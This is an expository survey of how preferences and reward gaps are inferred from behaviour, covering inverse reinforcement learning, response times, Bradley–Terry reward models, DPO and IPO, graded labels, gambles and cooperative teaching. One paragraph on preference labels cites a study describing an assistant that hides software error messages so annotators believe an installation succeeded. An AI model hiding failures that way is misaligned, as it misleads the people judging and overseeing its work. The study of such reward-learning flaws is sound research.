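When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so the explanations with a tea lover and a tea hater are about equally simple. The explanation with a fixed habit is among the simplest, because it requires only a description of the behavior.

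The true explanation of a person's choices is probably much longer, since it must describe their biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the true explanation is longer is an argument rather than a proof, and the length of an explanation written as a program also depends on the programming language.

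Without further assumptions, acting on the person's behalf is risky. Whatever the observer does, at least one reward that fits the person's behavior would make the loss half the maximum or more. But Armstrong and Mindermann write that this is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behavior. An observer could start with a few of these assumptions.

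In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) try to learn a person's biases from their behavior. They first assume that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough to infer the reward, because a person who always picks the worst option is also consistent. So they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. In the second case, the observer learns how the person plans from the tasks with known rewards, then uses this to infer the reward in the others.

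Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people with various biases, then used it to infer their rewards. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned so inexactly that its errors outweighed this benefit, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. The assumptions get around the impossibility result but didn't lead to a better method in practice.

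More recently, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examined whether an observer can identify a person's biases at all. Its method is to change the feedback a person receives, rather than only observe what they do.

### What response times add

An observer can also replace some assumptions with data on how long people take to decide. People usually decide faster when the options are further apart in value, and this holds even when they are deciding which of two numbers is larger. Oddly, this means they usually spend the most time on decisions that matter least, because the options are close in value.

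Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use this pattern to deal with unknown noise. They start from a known result that if the noise can have any shape, an observer can't tell from choice frequencies which of two options a person prefers on average. In the paper's example, someone chooses between $1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of $20, and their attitude to risk changes from day to day. They take the sure dollar 60 percent of the time, but they never prefer it by more than 0.83. On their boldest days they prefer the gamble by as much as 2.31, and on average they prefer it by 0.05. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the dollar.

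An observer can avoid this mistake by using response times to count how often the person has chosen each option within one second, within two seconds and so on. If one option is ahead at every cutoff, the person prefers it on average, whatever the shape of the noise. The observer needs to assume only that larger differences lead to faster choices. In the example, the person chooses fastest on their boldest days and always picks the gamble then, but the sure dollar is ahead in the final count. Neither option leads at every cutoff, so the observer draws no conclusion and avoids the mistake.

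If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two gaps is larger. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 80 percent of the time, and tea is better by Δ on average. The momentary difference is below 0 on the 20 percent of occasions when they pick coffee, so by symmetry it is above 2Δ on another 20 percent. Because larger differences produce faster choices, these occasions are the fastest quarter of the tea choices. The slowest choice in that quarter therefore shows how long the person takes when the difference is 2Δ.

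If the person picks tea over water 90 percent of the time, the observer would look at the fastest ninth of the tea choices instead. The shorter of these two times belongs to the larger gap. In general, the fraction is (1 − p)/p, where p is how often the person picks the better option. The average response time wouldn't be a reliable guide.

If the observer also assumes that the noise is the same for every pair, the observer can predict exactly how often the person would choose each option in a pair the person has never faced. The paper's published 2021 version reports that these predictions were remarkably accurate.

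Response times can also help when the choices come from a crowd. The 300 people who prefer salad by 10 would choose quickly, and the 700 who prefer soup by 1 would take longer. Salad would therefore lead among choices made before an early cutoff, and the canteen could see that soup's higher sales might be misleading. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) develops a method of this kind for comparing the preferences of groups in surveys.

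But speed is also hard to compare between people. Ben may choose faster than Ana because he cares more, or because he is quick about everything. Habit can mislead too. Someone who habitually takes the sure option may do so instantly even when they value both options almost equally, and an observer who relied on speed would think they had a strong preference.

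## Do noisy preference labels carry the same information?

Developers of language models usually learn what people value from comparisons rather than actions. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

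The usual way to turn labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of answers a and b, the probability that an annotator prefers a is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))].

This is the softmax rule for a menu of two answers, with β set to 1. With enough labels for the same two answers, the log-odds would give the value gap, as they did for tea and coffee.

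### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

Skalse and colleagues work out what can be learned from unlimited comparisons in tasks with many steps. Their annotator compares trajectories (complete sequences of situations and actions) or fragments of them. A noisy annotator chooses by applying the softmax rule to their total rewards, while a noiseless annotator always picks the one with the higher total.

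| Comparisons | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between any fragments (Theorem 3.8) | Only rewards for steps that can never happen |
| Noisy, between complete trajectories (Theorem 3.9) | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting situation, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noiseless, between any fragments (Theorem 3.10) | At least the unit of reward; in some tasks, any change that keeps single-step rewards in the same order and leaves zero at zero |

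(Noiseless comparisons also leave open the rewards for impossible steps.)

By Theorem 3.8, noisy preference labels can reveal more about the reward than softmax actions can. An observer of actions cannot distinguish the park lover from the keen walker, but an annotator can judge a single step by itself. With β = 1, the park lover would prefer an hour at home to the walk to the park 73 percent of the time, while the walker would prefer the walk 95 percent of the time. The annotator can also compare an hour at home with an empty fragment, which is worth 0, and this determines the absolute level of the reward as well as the differences between rewards.

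If the annotator compares only complete trajectories that all start at home, the ambiguity returns, because the park lover and the walker give every trajectory the same total.

Annotators normally compare two language model answers to the same prompt, so their labels can't show whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that adding a constant to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt doesn't change which language model is best, because a model doesn't affect which prompts it gets.

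Skalse and colleagues point out that noiseless comparisons are more ambiguous than noisy ones. In the kitchen, noiseless comparisons of single drinks can't separate case A, where coffee is worth 2, from case B, where it is worth 1. Comparing longer sequences can. Ignoring the discount, two mornings of coffee are better than one of tea and one of water in case A, by 4 to 3, but worse in case B, by 2 to 3. How much a noiseless annotator reveals therefore depends on which sequences the task allows, which is why Theorem 3.10 gives a range instead of a single answer.

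Skalse and colleagues themselves say that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Errors unrelated to the answers, like those at the drinks machine, don't reveal how much more a person values one answer than another. Unlimited data means that annotators judge every pair many times.

Even then, the labels measure what annotators believe about an answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and hides the error messages. If annotators see no error and assume the installation worked, their choices reveal how good the result looks to them. The log-odds formula then recovers the gap in apparent value with the same precision.

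### One label per pair

Preference datasets rarely satisfy the assumption of repeated judgments. Whitfill and Slocum report that they typically contain a single comparison of any two answers, and one label can't show how often an annotator would choose each answer. If an annotator prefers answer a, that label had a 73 percent chance if the gap between the answers is 1 and a nearly 100 percent chance if it is 10, so the label barely helps distinguish between the two gaps.

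The reward model can then estimate the size of a gap only from other pairs that it treats as similar. Davenport and colleagues could pool information this way because a few shared traits determined every film rating.

A reward model has no guarantee of such a simple structure. Suppose 1,000 pairs, each for a different prompt, differ only in that one answer cites a source. Annotators prefer the answer with the source in 730 of them. A reward model that treats all prompts alike can give citations only one value, and the best fit is log(730/270), or about 1. Now suppose that the 730 prompts were factual questions and the other 270 were requests for jokes. A reward model that can tell questions from jokes will find that annotators always want a source in the first case and never in the second. It will fit a huge gap in favor of citations for questions and a huge gap against them for jokes. The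 labels are the same for both models, but the inferred gap depends on which prompts the model can distinguish. (When different annotators label different pairs, their disagreements get mixed into these frequencies too, as with the canteen's soups and salads.)

The size of the gap between two responses matters because training a language model involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during one training run that used only the direction of each preference. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the prompts rose. If a model can improve either its spelling on one prompt or its medical advice on another, the developers need to know which improvement is larger.

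Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from ordinal comparisons. Their proof uses two sets of preferences that agree on the better answer to every prompt but give the prompts different importance. Both produce the same labels, so an algorithm must choose the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. The proof assumes that the annotator, like the optimal demonstrator, never makes mistakes. If the annotator made softmax mistakes, the two sets of preferences would produce different label frequencies, and enough labels per pair would reveal the difference.

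Their other objection applies even with repeated labels. Choice frequencies reflect how easily people can see a difference, and some easily seen differences hardly matter. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100 percent, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same large gap. Davidson and Marschak's choice between five and six cents is another example of this problem.

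### Gaps that grow without limit

When labels never conflict, the usual training method doesn't settle on any gap at all. It minimizes the logistic loss, which for a single label is

log(1 + exp(−gap)),

where the gap is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave to the label. Here is the average loss for 100 labels of the same pair:

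| Predicted gap | All 100 labels prefer a | 73 prefer a, 27 prefer b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1.357 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.700 |

In the last column, the 27 dissenting labels raise the loss when the gap is large, so the loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or 0.99. The middle column has no dissenting labels, so the loss keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows but never reaches it, and no finite gap is the best fit.

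The gaps can also grow without limit in a dataset where every pair is different. If a reward function agrees with every label, doubling it doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every label. This is possible with three labels that rank a above b, b above c and a above c. If the third label instead ranks c above a, the labels form a cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. So labels can conflict, and thereby limit the gaps, even if nobody judges a pair twice. But the more a network can memorize, the fewer conflicts remain. The size of the gaps then depends on when the developers stop training and on any penalty they place on large rewards.

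### The critique of direct preference optimization

In 2023 this problem became the center of a debate about direct preference optimization (DPO), a method published that year that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. In ordinary RLHF, the language model maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. A number τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is then another softmax:

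π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/τ),

where π(a) is the probability of writing answer a and π_ref(a) is the reference model's probability. DPO runs this formula backward. The gap between a and b becomes

τ × { log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − log[π(b)/π_ref(b)] },

and DPO puts this expression into the logistic loss in place of the reward model's gap.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) showed that if every label favors a, the loss pushes the gap toward infinity, so π(b) must go to zero. This happens for any positive τ, so the penalty meant to keep the model near its reference stops working. Labels can be unanimous even when people's preferences aren't. If people prefer a to b 80 percent of the time, three independent labels will all favor a with a probability of 51 percent.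 *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes the same point about datasets with one label per prompt, where every observed preference looks certain.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model overfits less because developers regularize that model. Regularization keeps the gaps between rewards finite, even though infinite gaps would fit the labels best, and this underfitting keeps the language model close to its reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

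The same paper proposes identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the expression in braces toward a fixed target of 1/(2τ) for every label. In the paper's simplest example, the reference model writes two answers equally often, and annotators always prefer the same one. DPO ends up always writing the preferred answer, whatever the value of τ. IPO writes it 51 percent of the time if τ is 10, 62 percent if τ is 1 and 99.3 percent if τ is 0.1.

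IPO keeps the gaps between responses from growing without limit, but it doesn't recover their true sizes. With one label per pair, a spelling correction and a medical correction have the same target gap, which the developer sets by choosing τ.

Later work has mostly continued in this direction. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to training with constraints, such as safety requirements, and lists several other methods derived from it. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use a method like DPO to train several copies of a model on separate parts of the data, then combine them by a worst-case rule that favors answers on which the copies agree. A lucky run of labels in one part will affect only one copy. For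 a simplified setting, they prove a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover one good policy, instead of every policy the model might adopt. All these methods limit the damage from gaps that the labels don't determine. The Bradley–Terry model still underlies RLHF and DPO.

### Response times and agreement

Another approach is to collect clues about how strong each preference is, along with the choice itself. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses clues such as how fast the annotator chose. Because some people answer everything quickly, the method compares response times only within a group, such as choices by the same annotator.

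If an annotator picks a over b in 1.2 seconds and c over d in 2.3 seconds, ResponseRank trains the reward model to make the reward gap between a and b larger than the gap between c and d. It uses another softmax, this time over comparisons, in which the probability that a comparison comes next in the ranking is proportional to the exponential of its gap. A dummy comparison with a gap of zero always comes last, which pushes the other gaps above zero. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry. Davidson and Marschak also used a ranking of gaps to construct their scale.

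Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated annotators with known rewards. The annotators made no mistakes in one setting and chose the worse item about 8 percent of the time in two others. The researchers measured order by accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the model picks the better item. They measured gap size by the Pearson distance correlation, which compares the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, ignoring their direction. The correlation is 1 if the predicted sizes are exactly proportional to the true ones and 0 if they are unrelated.

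ResponseRank improved on Bradley–Terry by both measures and matched its performance with 61 to 83 percent of the data. The advantage was largest for the annotators who made no mistakes, whose response times were also the least noisy. Shuffling the response times made the results notably worse, so much of the improvement came from the times. A method that assumed an exact formula linking time to value, and ignored differences in speed between groups, did worse than Bradley–Terry.

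The results were weaker with real annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset with 5,323 prompts and 227 crowdworkers, in which four people judged each pair. Response times didn't help, possibly because annotators also had to fill in ratings and justifications before they finished. Using annotators' statements about whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Using agreement among the four annotators raised the score by 3.0 points and matched the Bradley–Terry model's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs.

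The most useful clue in the real data was agreement among four people, which is a rough measure of choice frequency. A single label doesn't provide that information, and obtaining it took four judgments per pair. The 3.0 points also measure order, since RewardBench 2 checks whether a model ranks better answers higher. A model that orders answers better may also estimate the gaps between them better, but the 3.0 points don't establish this. Nobody knows the true gaps between real answers, so Kaufmann and colleagues couldn't calculate the distance correlation exactly for this dataset.

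### Graded labels

Some datasets record how much better annotators think one answer is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses labels with seven levels, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better". Developers had already used such grades, but they chose the numbers by hand. In one method, the developer assumes, without observing any frequencies, that annotators would choose the better answer 95, 85, 75 or 65 percent of the time, depending on which of four grades they gave. The log-odds formula converts these percentages into gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 between the two answers.

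Afsharrad and colleagues learn the boundaries between levels from the data. In their model, the annotator perceives the true gap plus logistic noise and reports the interval it falls in. Suppose the boundaries for levels 1, 2 and 3 are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If the true gap is 2, the annotator reports level 3 with 27 percent probability, level 2 with 35 percent and level 1 with 20 percent. If the gap were 10, the chance of a level 1 label would be about 1 in 8,000. A single level 1 label ("slightly better") is therefore strong evidence against a huge gap, which an ordinary preference label can't provide.

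The overall scale of the rewards and boundaries can still grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training example in the correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. The labels can show that one gap is several times another, but they don't determine the unit, so the researchers add a penalty on large boundaries.

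The researchers trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets and scored the results on two benchmarks. The best version of their method had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. These benchmarks test the order of preferences, so to test strength more directly, the researchers used a model to predict the grades of 448 held-out comparisons. It was exactly right on 29.7 percent and within one level on 72.5 percent. Reward models trained with the older methods, with boundaries fitted afterward, were exactly right on at most 16.1 percent and within one level on at most 48.7 percent. Guessing at random among the seven levels would be exactly right about 14 percent of the time.

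The graded model also made fewer and smaller errors than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It ranked 282 benchmark pairs wrongly, with an average reward gap of 0.50, while the Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 wrongly, with an average gap of 3.83. The drop in size is harder to interpret than the drop in number, because rewards have no natural unit and the penalty on boundaries probably shrinks all the gaps, including those for correctly ranked pairs.

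Afsharrad and colleagues then corrupted the labels. Moving every label by one level hardly affected the benchmark average, which stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random also did little harm, and the model still learned something useful when half were random. This shows that information about which answer is better survives a good deal of noise. But a label that moves from "slightly better" to "better" still favors the same answer, so the test provides little evidence about whether information about how much better it is also survives.

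### Flipping a third of the labels

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested Bradley–Terry noise on a larger scale. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human, so the true rewards were known. The researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used each answer in only one pair, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, once with noiseless labels and once with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. The noise reversed 33.6 percent of the labels.

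They then generated up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked up the true reward of the answer the small model ranked highest. Their theory predicts that the best achievable improvement grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1 percent with noisy ones. For a model about three times as large, the figures were 98.9 and 96.3 percent.

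These percentages describe the shape of the curve but don't show how much the noise reduced true reward at a given number of comparisons. A model trained on noisy labels could improve along the same kind of curve and still always lag behind one trained on noiseless labels. The theory gives the same upper limit on improvement with and without noise, but the improvement it guarantees under noise depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of rewards. In the proof, a noisy annotator compares every pair in a set of answers once, and each answer is ranked by the share of its comparisons that it wins. This averages out the noise only if each answer is compared with many others. Aouad and colleagues suspect that the looser fit has the same cause, and that noisy labels need more comparisons before the predicted pattern becomes clear.

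Noise could only hurt in the main test, because picking the favorite answer requires only the order of the scores. Doubling all the scores, or stretching the gaps between them unevenly, would select the same answers. In a second test, the researchers weighted answers by the exponential of their scores, so relative gaps had some influence, and the fits were similar. But they never compared the predicted gaps with the true ones, where the noisy labels could have had an advantage. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reversal rate of 33.6 percent corresponds to a gap of about 0.7. Measuring one such gap to within 10 percent would take about 970 labels of the same pair, and the study had only one label per pair.

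## Can value gaps be learned without relying on mistakes?

The observer in the kitchen, who couldn't ask questions or change the options, couldn't tell case A from case B by watching a perfect demonstrator. Without these limits, an observer can learn about value gaps even from someone who never makes a mistake. The observer can offer the person gambles, watch them in different environments, or let them teach.

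### Finding the switching point

The friend's choice between a sure coffee and a café that has tea with probability p, and otherwise only water, can also serve as a measurement. If the observer offers it to a perfect demonstrator each morning and gradually raises p, the person switches from coffee to the café at p = 2/3 in case A and at p = 1/3 in case B. The switching point shows how far coffee is from water on the way to tea:

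p = (coffee − water) / (tea − water).

One choice at p = 0.5 separates the two cases. If coffee could have any value between those of water and tea, the observer would next try p = 0.75 or 0.25, depending on the choice, and keep halving the range. Seven choices locate coffee's value to within 1 percent of the distance from water to tea. By comparison, the observer needs about 510 choices from a softmax demonstrator with β = 1 to measure a gap of 1 to within 10 percent.

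John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the theory behind this method in the 1940s. They proved that if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Baccelli and Mongin explain that as long as the observer uses this averaging rule, only the zero point and unit of these numbers are arbitrary.

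Skalse and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps (Theorem 3.12). A person who ranks gambles over complete trajectories reveals everything about the reward that comparing the trajectories with softmax noise would reveal, except its unit. An observer can learn the unit from the noisy comparisons only if they know β. Gambles also leave the same ambiguity about potential shaping, so if every trajectory starts at home, an observer can't use them to tell the park lover from the keen walker.

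With real people, the search is less reliable. In case A, a softmax demonstrator with β = 1 answers the first question wrongly 38 percent of the time, and every later question then falls in the wrong half of the range. A slower method is to repeat each gamble many times and find the p at which the choices split evenly. For a softmax demonstrator in case A, this happens at p = 2/3 whatever β is, so the observer doesn't need to know β. Mosteller and Nogee used this approach with money in 1951. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) also allows for people who answer the same question differently at different times, and combines gambles with the softmax rule for two options.

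A more serious problem is that people may not value a gamble at the average of its outcomes. In an experiment in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects faced each of nine pairs of options five times, and only about 21 percent of them behaved as expected-utility theory predicts. The form of the question matters too. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes a common finding that people seem more averse to risk when they choose between options than when they state what a gamble is worth to them. For example, someone may choose a sure 14 over an even chance of 30, but value the same gamble at more than 14.

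### Doctors and thresholds

An observer doesn't always have to set up gambles, because many ordinary decisions already involve them. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack without knowing whether the patient is having one. Treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack carries a loss of c, and failing to treat a patient who is having one carries a loss of 1 − c. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so they can be scaled to add up to 1. Even a doctor who always makes the best possible decision will sometimes be wrong, but these errors come from missing information and aren't mistakes in the sense used so far.

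If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating the patient has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and not treating them has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treatment is the better choice when

q ≥ c.

A doctor with c = 0.1 therefore treats everyone whose chance of a heart attack is at least 10 percent. To this doctor, a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer who knows q for every patient can estimate c from the riskiest patient the doctor sent home and the least risky one the doctor treated, since c must lie between their probabilities.

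How soon the observer can pin down c depends on how many patients are close to the threshold. Let ε be the error the observer will accept in c, and let p_c be the density of cases near the threshold, so that each patient has a chance of at least p_c × ε of falling within ε above it, and the same chance of falling within ε below it. The probability that none of m patients falls just above the threshold is at most exp(−m × p_c × ε), and the same is true just below it. To keep the total risk of missing either side below δ, the observer needs

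m = log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If nine patients in ten are clear cases and only the rest are spread evenly, it takes 738. Halving the error takes twice as many decisions, whereas an observer who counts softmax mistakes needs four times as many choices.

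Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also prove that if every case is clear, no number of decisions will reveal c. Nobody would quarantine a traveler whose perfectly accurate test was negative, so that decision shows nothing about how an official weighs public health against freedom of movement. Officials with different priorities may well disagree about a traveler who has some symptoms and no test result.

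The method also works for some doctors who make mistakes. A doctor in a hurry might consider only blood pressure and heart rate, but make the best possible use of them. If the observer knows this, they can recalculate each patient's probability from those two measurements alone and find c with the same number of decisions. If the observer doesn't know what the doctor looked at, the number of decisions needed grows roughly with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the guarantee requires an extra technical condition.

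Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the probabilities and that the doctor minimizes expected cost, and they acknowledge that neither may be true in practice. The doctor's own beliefs also matter. A doctor who thinks every risk is twice as high as it is, and treats patients when he believes their risk is at least 10 percent, will appear to have a threshold of 5 percent.

### Watching the same person in different environments

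In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer design the environments and watch an optimal demonstrator in each one. They assume that the reward depends only on the situation and that the observer sees what the demonstrator would do in every situation.

Suppose there are 100 situations. The observer sorts them into 50 pairs and builds an environment where the demonstrator can either stay in one situation of a pair or move to the other. The demonstrator's choices show which of the two is better. The next environment pairs up the better situations, so seven rounds are enough to find the best one, and another seven find the worst. For each of the other 98 situations, the observer then offers a choice like the one between coffee and the café: stay there, or take a gamble between the best and the worst. Seven more environments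 locate every reward to within 1 percent of the range.

These 21 environments determine the reward except for its zero point and unit. Amin and Singh prove that no observer of optimal behavior could learn more, because rewards that differ only in these two ways lead to the same optimal behavior in every environment. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of situations and ε is the acceptable error. (Cao and colleagues needed only two suitable environments, but their demonstrators were softmax.)

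Because few observers can rearrange a person's world so freely, Amin and Singh also tested a simulated demonstrator in 10 × 10 mazes where the observer could change only the walls. In these mazes, delay can replace the gamble. Suppose the demonstrator settles in cell y, four steps away, when cell x is eleven steps away. With a discount rate of 0.8, the seven extra steps reduce the value of x to 21 percent, so y must be worth at least 21 percent as much as x.

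In each simulation, one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. The researchers measured the largest error in any cell's estimated reward. With a single maze, this error was above 5 even for the best combination of maze and settings they tried. After 25 random mazes it was 0.97, almost as large as the smaller rewards. When the observer instead picked each maze to rule out as many rewards as possible, the error fell to 0.27.

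An observer can also add rewards of known size without changing the environment. In the kitchen, the observer might offer a bonus worth 1.5 for drinking coffee. The person would switch from tea to coffee in case A, where the gap is 1, but not in case B, where it is 2. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves that raising and lowering such bonuses can identify the reward to within an error of ε, using a number of demonstrations that grows only with log(1/ε), however many situations there are. Because the bonuses come in known units, only the zero point remains unknown. But the observer has to know what the bonus is worth to the person. If the bonus is money, someone who cares little about money will seem to have a strong preference for tea.

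The same paper considers a machine that can't choose its tasks. The machine proposes a way of doing each new task, and the person demonstrates the right way only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that needs at most a constant times d² × log(d/ε) corrections, even if an adversary chooses the tasks. Here the machine learns from its own mistakes rather than the person's. It may never learn the full reward. For example, if the same task comes up every day, the machine learns nothing after the first correction, though it can then do that task perfectly.

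### Teaching on purpose

The perfect demonstrator discussed so far ignores the observer. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a person and a robot that both try to maximize the person's reward, although only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to accept a slightly worse result now if it helps the robot do better later.

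In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each kind. To the person, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The best strategy is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5.

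Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. Each cell of a grid had a reward made up of 3 or 10 overlapping features, and the robot didn't know how much each feature mattered. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the time, then the robot started from a random place and acted alone. An expert who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. A teacher gave up some reward to make the route's mix of features closer to the one the robot should later aim for. In the paper's illustrated example, the teacher visited both areas of high reward.

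The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random rewards for each number of features. They measured how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true reward, how far its estimate was from the true reward, and how much the behavior it predicted differed from the behavior under the true reward. Teaching was better on all three measures, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (F > 962, p < 0.0001 for each). The F statistic compares the difference between the two kinds of demonstration with the random variation in the results, so it doesn't measure how much the robot gained.

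The robot interpreted the demonstrations with the maximum entropy method, which assumes some noise. In a follow-up test, it did best when it assumed the teacher was moderately noisy, even though the teacher's departures from the best route were deliberate. A robot that assumed random behavior learned nothing, and one that assumed perfect behavior couldn't tell apart the many rewards that share the same best route.

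Deliberate departures from the best choice can give up far less value than accidental ones. In case A, the softmax demonstrator with β = 1 gives up about 365 units of value over 1,000 mornings, whereas a teacher could give up 1 unit by drinking coffee once to show that it is close behind tea. But the observer has to know that the coffee is a lesson. If they treat one coffee in 1,000 mornings as a softmax mistake, they will estimate a gap of log(999), or 6.9, and conclude that coffee is far behind tea.

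A teacher can also help without departing from optimal behavior, by choosing which situations to demonstrate. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) gives a six-cell example in which a demonstration that starts in the top right corner and avoids a gray cell reveals as much as the demonstrator's whole policy. A demonstration from another cell leaves open the possibility that gray and white cells are equally bad. This kind of teaching saves time, but in a single environment it can't reveal more than the whole optimal policy does, so it can't distinguish between rewards in the feasible reward set. Brown and Niekum also cite a 2016 experiment by Ho and colleagues in which people performed a task differently when they were teaching it than when they were just doing it.

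### Do the two scales agree?

Suppose a person's choices among drinks fit case A, but the person dislikes uncertainty and goes to the café only if the chance of tea is at least 80 percent. On a scale where water is 0 and tea is 3, coffee's value is 2.4 when estimated from the gambles and 2 when estimated from the frequencies of the person's mistakes. The friend who has to choose between the kiosk and the café should use 2.4, because that number includes the person's attitude to risk.

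Neither number necessarily shows how strongly the person prefers one drink to another. If someone prefers an even chance of tea or water to a sure coffee, rearranging the utilities shows that the utility gap between tea and coffee is larger than the gap between coffee and water. Baccelli and Mongin argue that the rearranged inequality still describes only a preference about risk, because none of the theory's conditions involve strength of preference. They make the same objection to scales based on choice frequencies.

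They also repeat the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a boy who is offered a pony, a bicycle or a better bicycle. He wavers between the pony and either bicycle, but always picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one. Suppose he picks the pony over the ordinary bicycle 55 percent of the time, and the better bicycle over the pony 55 percent of the time. Softmax then predicts that he will pick the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 60 percent of the time. His hesitation about the pony may come from the difficulty of comparing such different things.

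*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) supports this explanation. It finds that mistakes depend on the value gap relative to how dissimilar the options are, even after controlling for the gap itself. Choice frequencies therefore partly measure how easy two options are to compare. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) is more favorable to using choice frequencies to measure differences in utility. It treats these differences as both the intensity of a preference and the ease of a comparison. Savage's boy is a problem for this view because, in his case, the intensity of a preference doesn't match the ease of the comparison.

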